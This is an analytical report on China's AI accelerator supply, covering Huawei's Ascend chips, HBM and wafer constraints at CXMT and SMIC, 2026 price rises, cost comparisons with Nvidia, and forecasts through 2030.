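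Chinese companies acquired about 208 million gigabytes of foreign HBM before the controls took effect, so CXMT's entire 2026 output replaces about a sixth of it. The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM have 0.5% of the computing power of Nvidia's 2026 output and 1.4% of its memory bandwidth.

### Smaller dies and SMIC's wafers

HBM supply limits how many 950DTs Huawei can make. The 950PR does not use HBM, so Huawei could make more of them until it ran out of logic dies, packaging or LPDDR. Its supply of logic dies depends mainly on SMIC.

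Huawei made the 950 much easier for SMIC to manufacture. The 910C has two logic dies of about 665 mm², while the 950 has two of about 400 mm². The yield formula shows how much this could help, with the 0.26 defects per square centimetre from the Kirin phone processor as the example and with incomplete dies at the wafer's edge left out this time:

| | Whole dies per wafer | Yield | Good dies | Packages' worth |
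|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two 665 mm² dies | 80 | 18% | 14 | 7 |
| Two 400 mm² dies | 143 | 35% | 51 | 25 |

Each wafer supplies about three and a half times as many packages. Computing power per wafer rises less, from about 5.6 to 12.8 H100-equivalents, or 2.3 times, because a 950 counts as fewer H100-equivalents than a 910C. This calculation is only an illustration, because SMIC does not publish its yields, the Kirin figure is an assumption, and the 950 uses a newer process that may have more defects.

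At these yields, SMIC would seem to have plenty of wafers. Patel and colleagues conservatively put its capacity for 7 nm and more advanced processes at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. If 80% of packages work, 1.07 million 950s need about 53,000 wafers. The 430,000 910Cs need another 76,000 if SMIC makes all of their dies. Together they need 129,000 wafers a year, or nearly 11,000 a month. That is about a quarter of SMIC's capacity at the start of 2026, and less if Huawei still had dies from TSMC.

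Patel and colleagues also concluded that SMIC was no longer the bottleneck. They say that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough to produce millions of Ascend dies per month, which cannot be right as written, because that many wafers would produce only 1.6 million dies of 665 mm² even if every whole die worked. At the illustrative yield, they would supply about 3.4 million good dies a year, so Patel and colleagues may have meant millions per year.

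Their conclusion depends heavily on yield, which they describe as poor. If the defect density were twice as high, 18 of the 143 smaller dies on a wafer would work, and only two or three of the 80 larger ones. Making the same 1.5 million accelerators would then take about 570,000 wafers, three-quarters of them for the 910C. That is more than SMIC could make in a year at 45,000 a month. Huawei would surely stop ordering 910C dies from SMIC long before that point, which is another reason to expect it to save its TSMC dies for the 910C and have SMIC make the smaller die.

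SMIC's cycle time delays any increase in output. JPMorgan estimates it at eight months, while Epoch AI estimates five months for memory. With an eight-month cycle, a wafer for an accelerator due in December 2026 has to start by the end of April. If SMIC's capacity grows steadily from 45,000 to 60,000 wafers a month over the year, it will have reached only 50,000 by the end of April, and most of the year's new capacity will add no output until 2027.

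A long cycle also slows improvements in yield. An engineer who changes an early step may wait most of a year to see how the finished dies turn out. SMIC can complete one and a half cycles a year, while TSMC, at about three months per wafer, can complete four. Test structures and inspections along the way give engineers earlier clues, so the difference in learning is probably smaller than this, but SMIC still learns more slowly.

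SMIC also cannot devote all of its wafers to Huawei's accelerators. In 2025 it gave them a fairly small share, because small phone processors yield better and made more business sense. At a 70% yield, ten million processors the size of the Kirin 9020 require about 31,000 wafers, and Huawei sells tens of millions of phones. TSMC makes the phone processors for Oppo and Xiaomi, which reduces some of the demand for SMIC's production lines. But TrendForce has warned that other Chinese accelerator designers are competing with Huawei for the same lines.

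In September 2026, according to 郑, Xu admitted that production capacity was too tight to meet even Chinese demand and that Huawei could not expand abroad in the short term. Xu may have meant a shortage of memory, wafers or packaging. Memory is still the most likely limit on 950DT production. For the 950PR, the wafer numbers allow for 750,000 chips, but yields are too uncertain to say how many more SMIC could make.

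### Huawei's own factories

Huawei is trying to reduce its dependence on SMIC. According to Patel and colleagues, it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking machines in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer two years after it had bought almost none. They believe Huawei owns and operates several fabs through a network of shell companies, and that some of these fabs are not under American export controls. Huawei's toolmaking company, SiCarrier, has raised $2.8 billion and is trying to copy foreign machines.

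Patel and colleagues cite reports that these fabs together could outproduce SMIC in 2026, which seems too early. In September 2025 they wrote that Huawei was still outsourcing all its high-volume chip production to SMIC, and Epoch AI's study of Huawei's 2026 chips assumes the same. Even TSMC, with far more experience, needs one or two years to bring a completed fab to full output. Huawei's fabs may well matter later in the decade, but there is little sign of them in the 2026 numbers. They also would not increase the supply of 950DTs while HBM is the limit.

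### The other Chinese designers

Huawei made about half of the Chinese accelerators that reached customers in 2025. The market research firm IDC counted about four million accelerator cards shipped in China that year, according to 张:

| Designer | Cards shipped in China, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,200,000 |
| Huawei | 812,000 |
| T-Head, owned by Alibaba | 265,000 |
| Kunlunxin, Baidu's chip company | 116,000 |
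| Cambricon | 116,000 |
| Other Chinese designers | About 340,000 |

IDC's figure for Huawei is close to the 805,000 that Patel and colleagues gave, and is further evidence against the US government's estimate of 200,000. It does not measure how much of each accelerator came from China.

The rest of the table needs care because "cards" can mean very different products. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI chips worldwide in 2025. If IDC were counting the same products, nearly half of them would have gone to China, which is hard to believe after a year of export restrictions. IDC presumably includes smaller cards that Epoch AI leaves out, and some of the Chinese cards are probably weak too. The 838,000 cards from Huawei's Chinese rivals could therefore represent much less computing power than Huawei's 812,000.

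HBM is an even tighter limit for these companies. In Epoch AI's model, a quarter of CXMT's HBM is left for companies other than Huawei in 2026. That is about 350,000 stacks, enough for roughly 70,000 chips like the 96-gigabyte 950DT. To match even their 2025 shipments, these companies would have to use stockpiled or smuggled HBM, put less memory on each card, or switch to slower types of memory.

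Chinese AI chipmakers do seem to be selling more. *国产AI芯片加速替代 昇腾950DT量产在即* (2026), an article on the Chinese finance portal 中财网, reports that three of them, which it does not name, had more revenue in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Revenue can also rise because of higher prices or more expensive products, so their output may not have doubled. Alibaba and Baidu have an advantage because they can plan chips for their own data centres and software, while Cambricon has to win customers such as ByteDance and then find the wafers and memory to supply them.

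Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM to fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as the other designers take more. That shift would not add to the total supply. If a Cambricon chip uses memory that would otherwise have gone into a 950DT, China gains computing power only if the Cambricon chip delivers more computing power per gigabyte than the 950DT.

### How two governments changed demand

Chinese AI companies generally chose Nvidia over Huawei when they could buy either, because Nvidia's software is more mature and moving a model to different hardware is risky. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Through 2025 and 2026, decisions in Washington and Beijing made it harder for Chinese companies to buy Nvidia chips.

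The US government stopped Nvidia's H20 sales to China in April 2025, but said in July that it would grant licences for them. According to Patel and colleagues, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented this as one of the concessions made to get China to resume exports of rare-earth materials. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from these sales.

By then Beijing had become less keen on the H20. At the end of July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, and officials later discouraged companies from buying it. In November, Reuters reported that China had ordered new data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Beijing was accepting less computing power in the short term to guarantee customers for its own chipmakers.

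The argument then moved to the H200, a much stronger chip. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licences case by case. Nvidia reportedly held roughly 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025. An H200 has the same rated arithmetic speed as an H100, so that stock had about 80% of the computing power that Epoch AI expects from all of Huawei's 2026 chips.

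That opening had closed by November 2026, when ServerNews described new bans that included H200 deliveries. ServerNews has also reported that Huawei's head claimed Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in Chinese sales. If he meant units, and Huawei sells all of the 1.5 million that Epoch AI expects, Nvidia's shipments to China must have fallen by more than 30% from IDC's figure for 2025. Much of Huawei's gain in market share would then have come from Nvidia's losses.

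Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips abroad. On 16 November 2026, the US moved to stop this with a rule that restricts sales of AI chips to outside operators' data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The new rules cover servers as well as chips (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). McQue, in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026), described the change as closing a loophole that had let Chinese companies use chips they could not import. Megaspeed, a data-centre operator in Singapore, was one company under suspicion.

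Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said the ban on remote access would hurt China's AI industry in the short term but speed up the development of domestic alternatives, according to ServerNews. Both effects are plausible, though the benefits would take longer to arrive. Guaranteed demand gives CXMT and SMIC a reason to invest, and more customers on Ascend would help Huawei find and fix problems in its software. But Huawei already could not fill its Chinese orders in September. A company that lost its rented Nvidia chips in November could join the queue for 950DTs, but CXMT would need at least five months to turn any extra wafers into memory for the 950DT.

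## What Chinese accelerators cost and why prices rose in 2026

Chinese accelerators became more expensive during 2026. Many people had expected them to get cheaper, and some still do.

### The case for cheap chips

Nvidia's profits are the simplest reason to expect competitors to sell cheaper chips. A B200 costs about a fifth of its selling price to make, so a company with the same costs could charge half as much and still earn a gross margin of 60%. China has at least half a dozen accelerator designers, and if they compete for the same customers, none should be able to keep margins like Nvidia's for long.

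The Chinese government also wants the industry to succeed. An opinion article in Fortune (2025) argued that China would accept high costs at first, especially for military and strategic uses, because it could lower them later through scale and manufacturing skill. Cheap loans could also help. theCUBE Research cites a *Wall Street Journal* estimate, which Huawei disputes, that the company received up to $75 billion in state support. More than $30 billion of this was credit that state banks offered to Huawei's customers, and analysts said it let Huawei undercut its rivals by about 30%. The estimate covers Huawei's business as a whole, but the same banks could lend to a foreign government to buy Ascend chips.

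DeepSeek said in April 2026 that the price of using its V4-Pro model could fall significantly in the second half of the year, once Huawei was shipping Ascend 950 supernodes in quantity, Reuters reported. Analysts at Bernstein, cited by Wccftech, think China's supply of AI chips could exceed its demand by 2028. But the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, expects China's shortage to get worse because demand for computing power there is growing exponentially.

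### Solar panels, batteries and older chips

China has made other advanced products cheap. In 2024 it produced 86% of the world's solar panels and more than 92% of the cells, wafers and purified silicon that go into them, according to CSIS's *China’s Solar Industry Is in Upheaval*. Semiconductor Engineering reports that China has more than half of the market for solar power, electric cars and batteries.

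Solar panels became cheap largely because China built too many factories. *China's solar price war starts to ease* (Cuello Franco, 2026) shows that capacity for polysilicon, the purified silicon used in the panels, grew even faster than production after 2021. An idle factory earns nothing, so its owner will accept almost any price that covers materials and electricity. On 6 August 2026, eight producers with more than 90% of China's effective capacity promised to stop selling below cost, and prices rebounded at once. Huawei, by contrast, has customers for more accelerators than it can make, so it has little reason to sell them below cost.

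Solar manufacturers could also expand every stage of production inside China, while CXMT is only beginning to make the HBM that a 950DT needs. Defects also matter more for accelerators, because a small flaw can ruin a logic die but usually lowers a solar cell's output only a little. Peddie (2026), in *Cambricon doubles revenue on domestic AI demand*, gives reported yields of about 20% for SMIC's 7 nm-class processes. At that yield, the price of one working die has to cover the cost of making five.

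Batteries are a closer match in this respect, since their manufacturers also have to find and remove faults in a difficult process. If SMIC doubled its yield, it would halve the cost of each working die. Patel and colleagues think even small improvements in yield beyond their forecast would let SMIC make several million Ascend dies from a smaller share of its capacity. But turning those dies into 950DTs also requires enough memory.

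Older generations of chips are the best precedent because they come from the same industry. Hutcheson, in *The Chip Insider®– China’s IC Market Flooding*, estimates that China now has enough capacity to meet almost all demand for such chips, and the resulting glut has made prices collapse. Chinese companies could buy most of the machines used to make these chips, which do not need HBM.

If these precedents apply to any accelerator, they should apply first to the 950PR, because it has fairly small logic dies and a slower memory that Chinese factories can probably make in quantity. But its price rose by about a third in 2026.

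### The price rises

The fullest account is Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (10 September 2026), based on information from three people familiar with the matter. The table converts the article's prices at Reuters' rate of 6.71 yuan to the dollar.

| Product | Earlier price | Price in September 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | About 167,000–208,000 yuan in July (implied) | Over 250,000 yuan ($37,300) | 20–50% |
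| Ascend 950PR | About 60,000 yuan at the start of the year | Over 80,000 yuan ($11,900) | About a third |
| Ascend 910C | About 90,000 yuan at the start of the year | Over 110,000 yuan ($16,400) | About 22% |
| Cambricon 690 | Not given | Not given | 20–30% in two months |

MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, two smaller Chinese designers, raised prices by about as much as Cambricon. Cambricon told a Chinese newspaper that it had not announced any price rises and warned investors against market rumours, according to Wallstreetcn's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价，部分产品两个月内涨幅达到20%至50%*. This leaves open the possibility that it raised prices without announcing it.

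Bloomberg reported a larger rise of 60%, presumably for the 950DT, in a headline reproduced in AInauten's *Huawei Lifted Prices for Its Best AI Chip By 60% This Summer*. A chip that rose 60% to 250,000 yuan would have started at about 156,000, slightly below the range that Reuters implies. The two reports could easily describe different customers or starting dates.

The 950PR's starting price is less clear. In March, BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei's new AI chip finds favour with ByteDance, Alibaba* (2026), a Reuters story, gave a planned price of 50,000 yuan, or 70,000 for a premium version with faster HBM. Around April, The Information reported that the price had risen 20% in recent weeks, after Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent ordered hundreds of thousands of chips. A 20% rise from 50,000 yuan gives 60,000, so the 60,000 yuan price that Reuters dates to the start of the year may be from the spring.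 The rise by September was 60% if measured from 50,000 yuan.

Some customers may also pay less than these prices. Huawei expected about $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). At the lower prices from the start of the year, the 750,000 950PRs and 430,000 910Cs in Epoch AI's estimate would bring in $12.5 billion, even without any 950DT sales. Large buyers may get discounts, or Huawei may be keeping many chips for its own cloud business. The $12 billion forecast was based on orders already received, so later sales could increase it.

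### Dearer memory and eager buyers

Reuters's sources attributed the price rises to the cost of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Since the United States restricted HBM sales in December 2024, Chinese chipmakers have relied more on grey-market suppliers, who typically charge several times what buyers outside China pay. Bloomberg attributed the rises to demand rapidly outstripping supply. Both causes are real, but a rough calculation suggests that demand caused most of the increase for at least one of Huawei's chips.

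A 950DT has up to 144 gigabytes of memory. At $15 a gigabyte, Epoch AI's assumption for HBM, and with a fifth of packages failing, the memory costs $2,700 per working chip. At four times that price, it costs $10,800. The $8,100 difference falls within the $6,200 to $12,400 that Huawei added to its quotes. Memory would explain the whole rise only if Huawei bought all of it on the grey market and the premium had appeared since July, and neither is likely. Epoch AI expects Chinese factories to supply the memory for three-quarters of the 950DTs made in 2026, although CXMT may have raised its prices too.

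The 910C is a better test of whether memory costs drove the price increases. In Epoch AI's model, the 910Cs made in 2026 use memory that Chinese companies stockpiled before 2025, so higher HBM prices did not make them more expensive to produce. Huawei still raised the chip's price by about $3,000, presumably because buyers would pay it.

The 950PR's price also rose by about $3,000, although the chip probably has no HBM. Memory alone could explain the increase only if the chip's 128 gigabytes cost about $19 a gigabyte more than before, which is more than the full price Epoch AI assumes for HBM. Other kinds of memory also became scarce in 2026, so higher costs probably account for part of the increase.

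Cambricon's customers must also have paid for any increase in its costs. Its net profit was 32% of revenue in 2025 and 40% in the third quarter of 2026, by Peddie's figures, and the company described its gross margin as high and stable. These margins are surprising because Cambricon depends heavily on a few large customers, who could normally demand discounts. In the first half of 2025, a single client, which Chinese media identify as ByteDance, supplied about 80% of its revenue.

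In 2026 ByteDance was seeking more chips from any supplier it could find. Reuters reported that Iluvatar CoreX doubled its planned 2026 deliveries to the company to 100,000 chips, partly by supplying chips it had meant to use itself. Demand for Huawei's chips had already jumped in April, when DeepSeek released V4 and China's biggest internet companies rushed to order hardware that could run it.

State support can make this worse. When Beijing tells state-funded data centres to use domestic chips, it gives Huawei and Cambricon more customers but no more memory. American policy has had a similar effect. After Washington restricted remote access to Nvidia chips in November, leading Chinese AI developers indicated they would move to domestic chips faster, according to a brokerage report cited in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand*. Pressure on prices has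 therefore probably increased since September.

The same arithmetic gives some support to the expectation that chips will eventually be cheap. Subtracting $10,800 of memory from a 950DT's $37,300 price leaves over $26,000 for Huawei's other costs and profit. Huawei does not publish those other costs, but if profit is a large part of the remainder, the price could fall quickly once buyers had enough chips to choose from.

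### What a dollar buys

In its study of Huawei's chips, Epoch AI assumed that Huawei's 950DT would cost about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. It compared their speed at arithmetic on four-bit numbers, a low-precision format suited to running trained models. The B300 can do 13.5 quadrillion of these operations a second and the 950DT 2 quadrillion, so at those prices the B300 provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. The B300 has twice the memory bandwidth at twice the price, so bandwidth per dollar is the same for both chips.

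The September prices change the result:

| Chip and price | Billion operations a second per dollar | B300's advantage | Megabytes a second of bandwidth per dollar | B300's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 at $40,000 | 338 | – | 200 | – |
| 950DT at $20,000 (assumed) | 100 | 3.4 times | 200 | None |
| 950DT at $37,300 | 54 | 6.3 times | 107 | 1.9 times |
| 950PR at $8,900 (start of 2026) | 224 | 1.5 times | 179 | 1.1 times |
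| 950PR at $11,900 | 168 | 2.0 times | 134 | 1.5 times |

A 950DT now costs nearly as much as a B300 but performs much worse. Reuters' reporting implies prices equivalent to $25,000 to $31,000 in July, so Epoch AI's assumption was already too low for customers who received those quotes.

Comparing the chips in four-bit arithmetic favours Nvidia, which designed the B300 to be especially fast at it. In eight-bit arithmetic, the B300 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 and the 950DT is about half as fast as an H100, so the B300's advantage per dollar falls to a little over fourfold.

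The 950PR is much better value than the 950DT for reading prompts, the work Huawei designed it for. But Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's closest Nvidia equivalent is the RTX Pro 6000, a smaller card with about the same rated speed and memory bandwidth. Based on these specifications, a buyer who can get that card for less than $11,900 has little reason to choose the 950PR.

Huawei's older 910C offers almost the same memory bandwidth per dollar as the B300. It moves about 3,200 gigabytes a second to and from memory and costs $16,400, or 195 megabytes a second per dollar. The 950DT costs more than twice as much as the 910C and has only 25% more bandwidth, but it also has hardware for eight-bit and four-bit arithmetic and faster links between chips. Some of its buyers may be unable to get a 910C, because Huawei is running out of the memory used in that chip.

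Most Chinese companies cannot legally import a B300, so for them this comparison is hypothetical. If the alternative is no accelerator, paying $37,300 for a 950DT may be reasonable. The comparison matters more to buyers in countries where both chips can be sold.

### From card prices to useful work

A buyer ultimately pays for answers or trained models, so the price of the card is only one part of the cost:

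cost of useful work = (price of the whole system + running costs over its life) ÷ (rated speed × share of that speed achieved × hours in use)

Software mostly affects the share of a chip's rated speed that is achieved. If a company's programs reached 40% of the rated speed on Nvidia's chips and 25% on Huawei's, the B300's advantage in arithmetic per dollar would grow from 6.3 times to 10. These percentages are invented, but SemiAnalysis measured a nearly fivefold difference between two programs on the same type of Nvidia rack, so the effect can be even bigger.

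Huawei has made the 950 easier to use. According to Epoch AI, earlier Ascends needed code written in a different style from Nvidia's, but the 950 has circuits that support Nvidia's style. Big Chinese companies that tested the 950PR were much happier with its compatibility and response speeds, according to BNN Bloomberg. Reuters reported that the 950PR performs significantly better than Nvidia's H20 but worse than the H200, but it didn't give the test results or the cost per answer.

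Moving software to a new kind of chip still takes engineers' time, which adds more to the cost of each card for small buyers. If four engineers spend a year on the work, at a total cost of $400,000, that adds $40 per card for a company with 10,000 cards and $4,000 per card, a third of the price of a 950PR, for a university with 100.

Networking also raises the cost of using weaker chips. A buyer would need 486 Ascend 950s to match the rated four-bit speed of the 72 B300s in one Nvidia rack. Huawei's new design holds 64 chips per rack, so they would fill about eight racks. Optical links connect those racks, while Nvidia connects the chips within its rack with copper. The extra switches and optical parts cost money, use power and can fail. The performance of a large Huawei system also depends on which chips need to exchange data, and Huawei does not publish the measurements needed to judge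 this.

Subsidies in China cut the energy bills of some of the largest data centres by up to half, according to Chatham House's *Low-cost Chinese AI models forge ahead, even in the US* (2025). Suppose a card and its cooling use one kilowatt around the clock and power costs eight cents a kilowatt-hour. The bill is about $700 a year, so halving it saves about $1,400 over four years. That is less than 4% of the price of a 950DT and about 12% of the price of a 950PR. The subsidy makes Chinese chips somewhat cheaper to run in China, but it doesn't lower the power bill of a buyer who installs them in Egypt or Brazil.

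Low prices for Chinese AI models are also weak evidence of cheap chips, because a company can make a model cheap to run through clever design, whatever the hardware costs. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that China has focused on spreading cheap models with downloadable weights partly because export controls limit its computing power.

DeepSeek raised its own prices after its April prediction. On 16 August it began charging $3.96 for a million tokens of V4-Pro output at busy times and half that at other times, up from $0.87, according to *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026). The new peak price is more than four times the old price, but the old price may have included the 75% discount DeepSeek was offering on V4-Pro in April. If the discount still applied, the full price was $3.48, and the new peak price is only 14% higher.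 DeepSeek was also preparing to sell shares to the public and had reasons to want more revenue. Still, its prices show that Ascend supply had not made V4-Pro cheaper by August, when Huawei had yet to ship 950DTs in quantity.

### Signs of a real fall in prices

Inside China, the clearest sign that greater supply is making chips cheaper would be a falling price for the same chip while its shipments rise. If price and shipments fell together, weaker demand would be the likelier explanation. A discount on the 950PR after its successor arrived would also be weak evidence, because old chips usually lose value.

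Cambricon shows why both numbers are necessary. It aimed to ship 500,000 accelerators in 2026, up from an estimated 116,000 in 2025, according to Peddie. Its 2025 revenue of 6.5 billion yuan averages about 56,000 yuan per card. At that average, its revenue of 9.5 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026 would represent about 170,000 cards, far behind the target. If it had shipped three-quarters of the target by then, its average price would have fallen by more than half, as the optimists predict. Slow shipments are much more plausible, given the reported price increases.

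A growing stock of unsold cards would be another sign. Cambricon held 11.7 billion yuan of inventory at the end of September, more than its revenue for the year to that point. Peddie thinks this could include wafers and HBM bought ahead of new products, which would suggest scarcity. The amount held as finished cards therefore matters more than the total.

Memory prices might fall before card prices do. TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026) says Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head are testing a newer type of HBM from CXMT. If CXMT can supply enough of it, grey-market sellers will have to lower their prices or lose customers. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, expects the worldwide memory shortage to last beyond 2027, so foreign suppliers seem unlikely to ease prices before then.

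Evidence from abroad would first require a completed sale. By August 2026 Huawei had spent more than a year trying to export Ascend chips without a confirmed deal, according to The Next Web's *Huawei bid to build Egypt’s AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling*. Huawei had offered the Egyptian government 2,008 chips, at least 1,408 of them from the 950 series. At the Chinese price for the 950DT, 1,408 chips would cost about $52 million. A much lower price would show that Huawei was willing to discount to win one contract, which it could do even during a shortage, because 2,008 chips are only about 0.1% of Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output. Cheap state loans could also hide the real price.

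Egypt might benefit from Huawei's bid even if Huawei loses. The US State Department has asked Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft about making a rival bid, and any discount they offered would be partly due to competition from Huawei. Buyers elsewhere would benefit only if American companies lowered their prices in many countries, including ones where Huawei had not bid.

Rental prices may give evidence sooner. Huawei's cloud division began offering Ascend 950 clusters abroad on 30 November, and customers can run the same model on them and on rented Nvidia chips. If Huawei's service costs less per answer at the same speed, and stays cheaper after any introductory discounts end, Chinese supply will have lowered the price of computing for at least some foreign buyers.

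## 2027 to 2031: plans and forecasts for Chinese supply

Huawei has announced accelerators for every year up to 2029. Its plans give a fairly good idea of how powerful each chip should be, but not of how many Huawei can make, which matters more for prices. That number depends mainly on how fast CXMT learns to produce HBM.

### The roadmap and Huawei's record

In September 2025 Huawei planned to release the Ascend 960 in the fourth quarter of 2027 and the 970 a year later. On 17 September 2026 Wang Tao announced two versions of the 960 with earlier release dates. The 960DT is now due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026).

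ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), a Russian report, gives the planned specifications. The table also includes the 950DT for comparison. Speeds are in quadrillions of operations per second.

| Chip | Date | Eight-bit speed | Four-bit speed | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT | 2026 | 1 | 2 | 144 | 4,000 |
| 960DT | First quarter of 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 | 9,600 |
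| 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 | 2 | 8 | 192 | 2,400 |
| 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 288 | 14,400 |
| 980 | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 384 | 38,400 |

Shilov (2026) pointed out in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* that the 960PR has twice the four-bit speed people had expected. Its eight-bit speed has not changed, and the 970's has fallen from the 4 quadrillion operations per second in the 2025 plan, according to *Ascend 910*, a reference page on Huawei's chips. H100-equivalents are based on eight-bit speed, so by that measure the 970 is now 10% weaker than in the 2025 plan, although it is 75% faster at four-bit work. The change mainly helps customers who run trained models in four-bit numbers.

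Everything below the first row is still a plan, but Huawei has kept to its dates so far. According to TrendForce, it launched the 950PR on time, on 20 March, in the Atlas 350 card. In June a Huawei executive said the company's cloud division would deploy the 950DT in August instead of the fourth quarter, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Brings Forward Ascend 950DT Deployment to August* (2026). The first known cluster opened in September, after August but still ahead of the original date.

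The delivered chips have been weaker than the announced ones. Huawei announced the 950PR with a four-bit speed of 2 quadrillion operations a second and 128 gigabytes of memory. The Atlas 350, which uses the 950PR, has a speed of 1.56 quadrillion and 112 gigabytes, and even the best 950PR in Huawei's technical documents reaches only 1.78 quadrillion, according to *Ascend 910*. The full design has 36 computing cores, but the Atlas 350 uses only 28. Switching cores off lets Huawei sell dies with a few defects, so low yields are a likely reason for the reduction. If all 750,000 of the 950PRs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 were like the Atlas 350, they would provide about 305,000 H100-equivalents instead of 380,000.

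A launch date also doesn't show how many chips Huawei will deliver. It could meet the date for the 960DT with a few thousand. After announcing the new dates, the company was still urging its suppliers to work faster and produce more, according to the Chinese article *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (罗夏, 2026).

### Three to four years behind

Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. The 970, for example, should come close to the B200 in late 2028, four years after the B200 arrived.

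The new roadmap implies a delay of about three years, which is within the same range. The 970 would perform 14 quadrillion four-bit operations a second, slightly more than the B300, which Nvidia was already selling in quantity in 2025. In eight-bit arithmetic, the 970 would be only about 80% as fast as the B300.

However, Epoch AI's forecast that Nvidia's best chip would be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027 now looks too pessimistic. That figure compares Nvidia's new Rubin (35 quadrillion four-bit operations a second) with the Ascend 950. If the 960DT arrives on time, the ratio falls to about nine, and the 960PR would reduce it to between four and five. Epoch AI's study still lists the 960 for late 2027, so it seems to predate the change of plan.

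### How many chips Chinese memory can support

Epoch AI also projects how much computing power Huawei could produce with Chinese HBM alone. It uses SemiAnalysis estimates of CXMT's wafer starts for HBM, which rise from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028.

If CXMT increases production steadily within each year, and with the same five-month lag as before, the wafers available for each year's chips are roughly as follows:

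| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM wafers started in time | 86,000–111,000 | 385,000 | 725,000 |
| Huawei's assumed share of CXMT's HBM | 75% | 70% | 65% |

With this memory, Huawei's output reaches just under a million H100-equivalents in 2028. Nvidia's reaches nearly 100 million, so Huawei would still produce only about 1% as much computing power. Epoch AI explains the gap by splitting it in two:

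gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte

In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and Nvidia's chips have 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, so its total computing power is about 197 times Huawei's. In 2028 Nvidia has 11 times as much HBM and 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte, so its total is 99 times Huawei's. The memory gap shrinks to less than a sixth of its 2026 size, but Huawei's total computing power only doubles relative to Nvidia's, from 0.5% to 1%.

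The second factor grows partly because Nvidia plans to use less memory relative to computing speed. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's main chip in 2028, the Rubin Ultra, will have almost three times the B300's four-bit speed and slightly less memory. Huawei is instead increasing memory faster than speed. Its 960DT has three times as much memory as the 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT but only twice the speed.

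Releasing the 960DT early might therefore reduce the total computing power Huawei produces. The memory in one 960DT would be enough for three of the smaller 950DTs, which together have 1.5 times the 960DT's speed and 1.25 times its bandwidth. Huawei may still prefer the 960DT because customers need fewer chips to hold a large model. Huawei could also offer a version with less memory.

Output may hardly grow in 2027. CXMT's wafer supply for that year's chips is 3.5 to 4.5 times that for 2026. If each wafer supplied as much usable memory as before, this would be enough for 950DTs equivalent to 420,000 to 540,000 H100s. Another 750,000 chips like the 950PR would add the equivalent of 380,000 H100s. The total of 800,000 to 920,000 is about the same as Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, when Huawei could still draw on its foreign memory. Better yields or more smuggling would increase the total.

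The 2028 projection already assumes that CXMT gets much better at making HBM. A million 960DTs would contain about 12 times as much memory as the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make with Chinese HBM in 2026. The number of wafers rises only 6.5 to 8.5 times, and Huawei gets a smaller share of them, so each wafer has to supply 1.6 to 2.1 times as much usable memory. If CXMT gets no more usable memory from each wafer than in 2026, Huawei's output in 2028 will be little more than half the projection.

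The gap could be smaller for several reasons. Huawei's output rises to 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028 when measured by memory bandwidth, which often matters more for generating answers. Other Chinese designers would use the rest of CXMT's HBM, so China as a whole might produce 50% more than Huawei. Reports of the Rubin Ultra's memory range from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte per chip, and Nvidia could make far fewer chips at the higher figure. But Epoch AI finds a gap of more than 20 times even at the extremes of its confidence intervals.

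### An optimistic 2030

Chinese memory production should keep growing after 2028. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Chinese companies start 2 million memory wafers a month at the end of 2030 and use 30% of them for HBM, about 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, 14 to 20 times its 2026 output.

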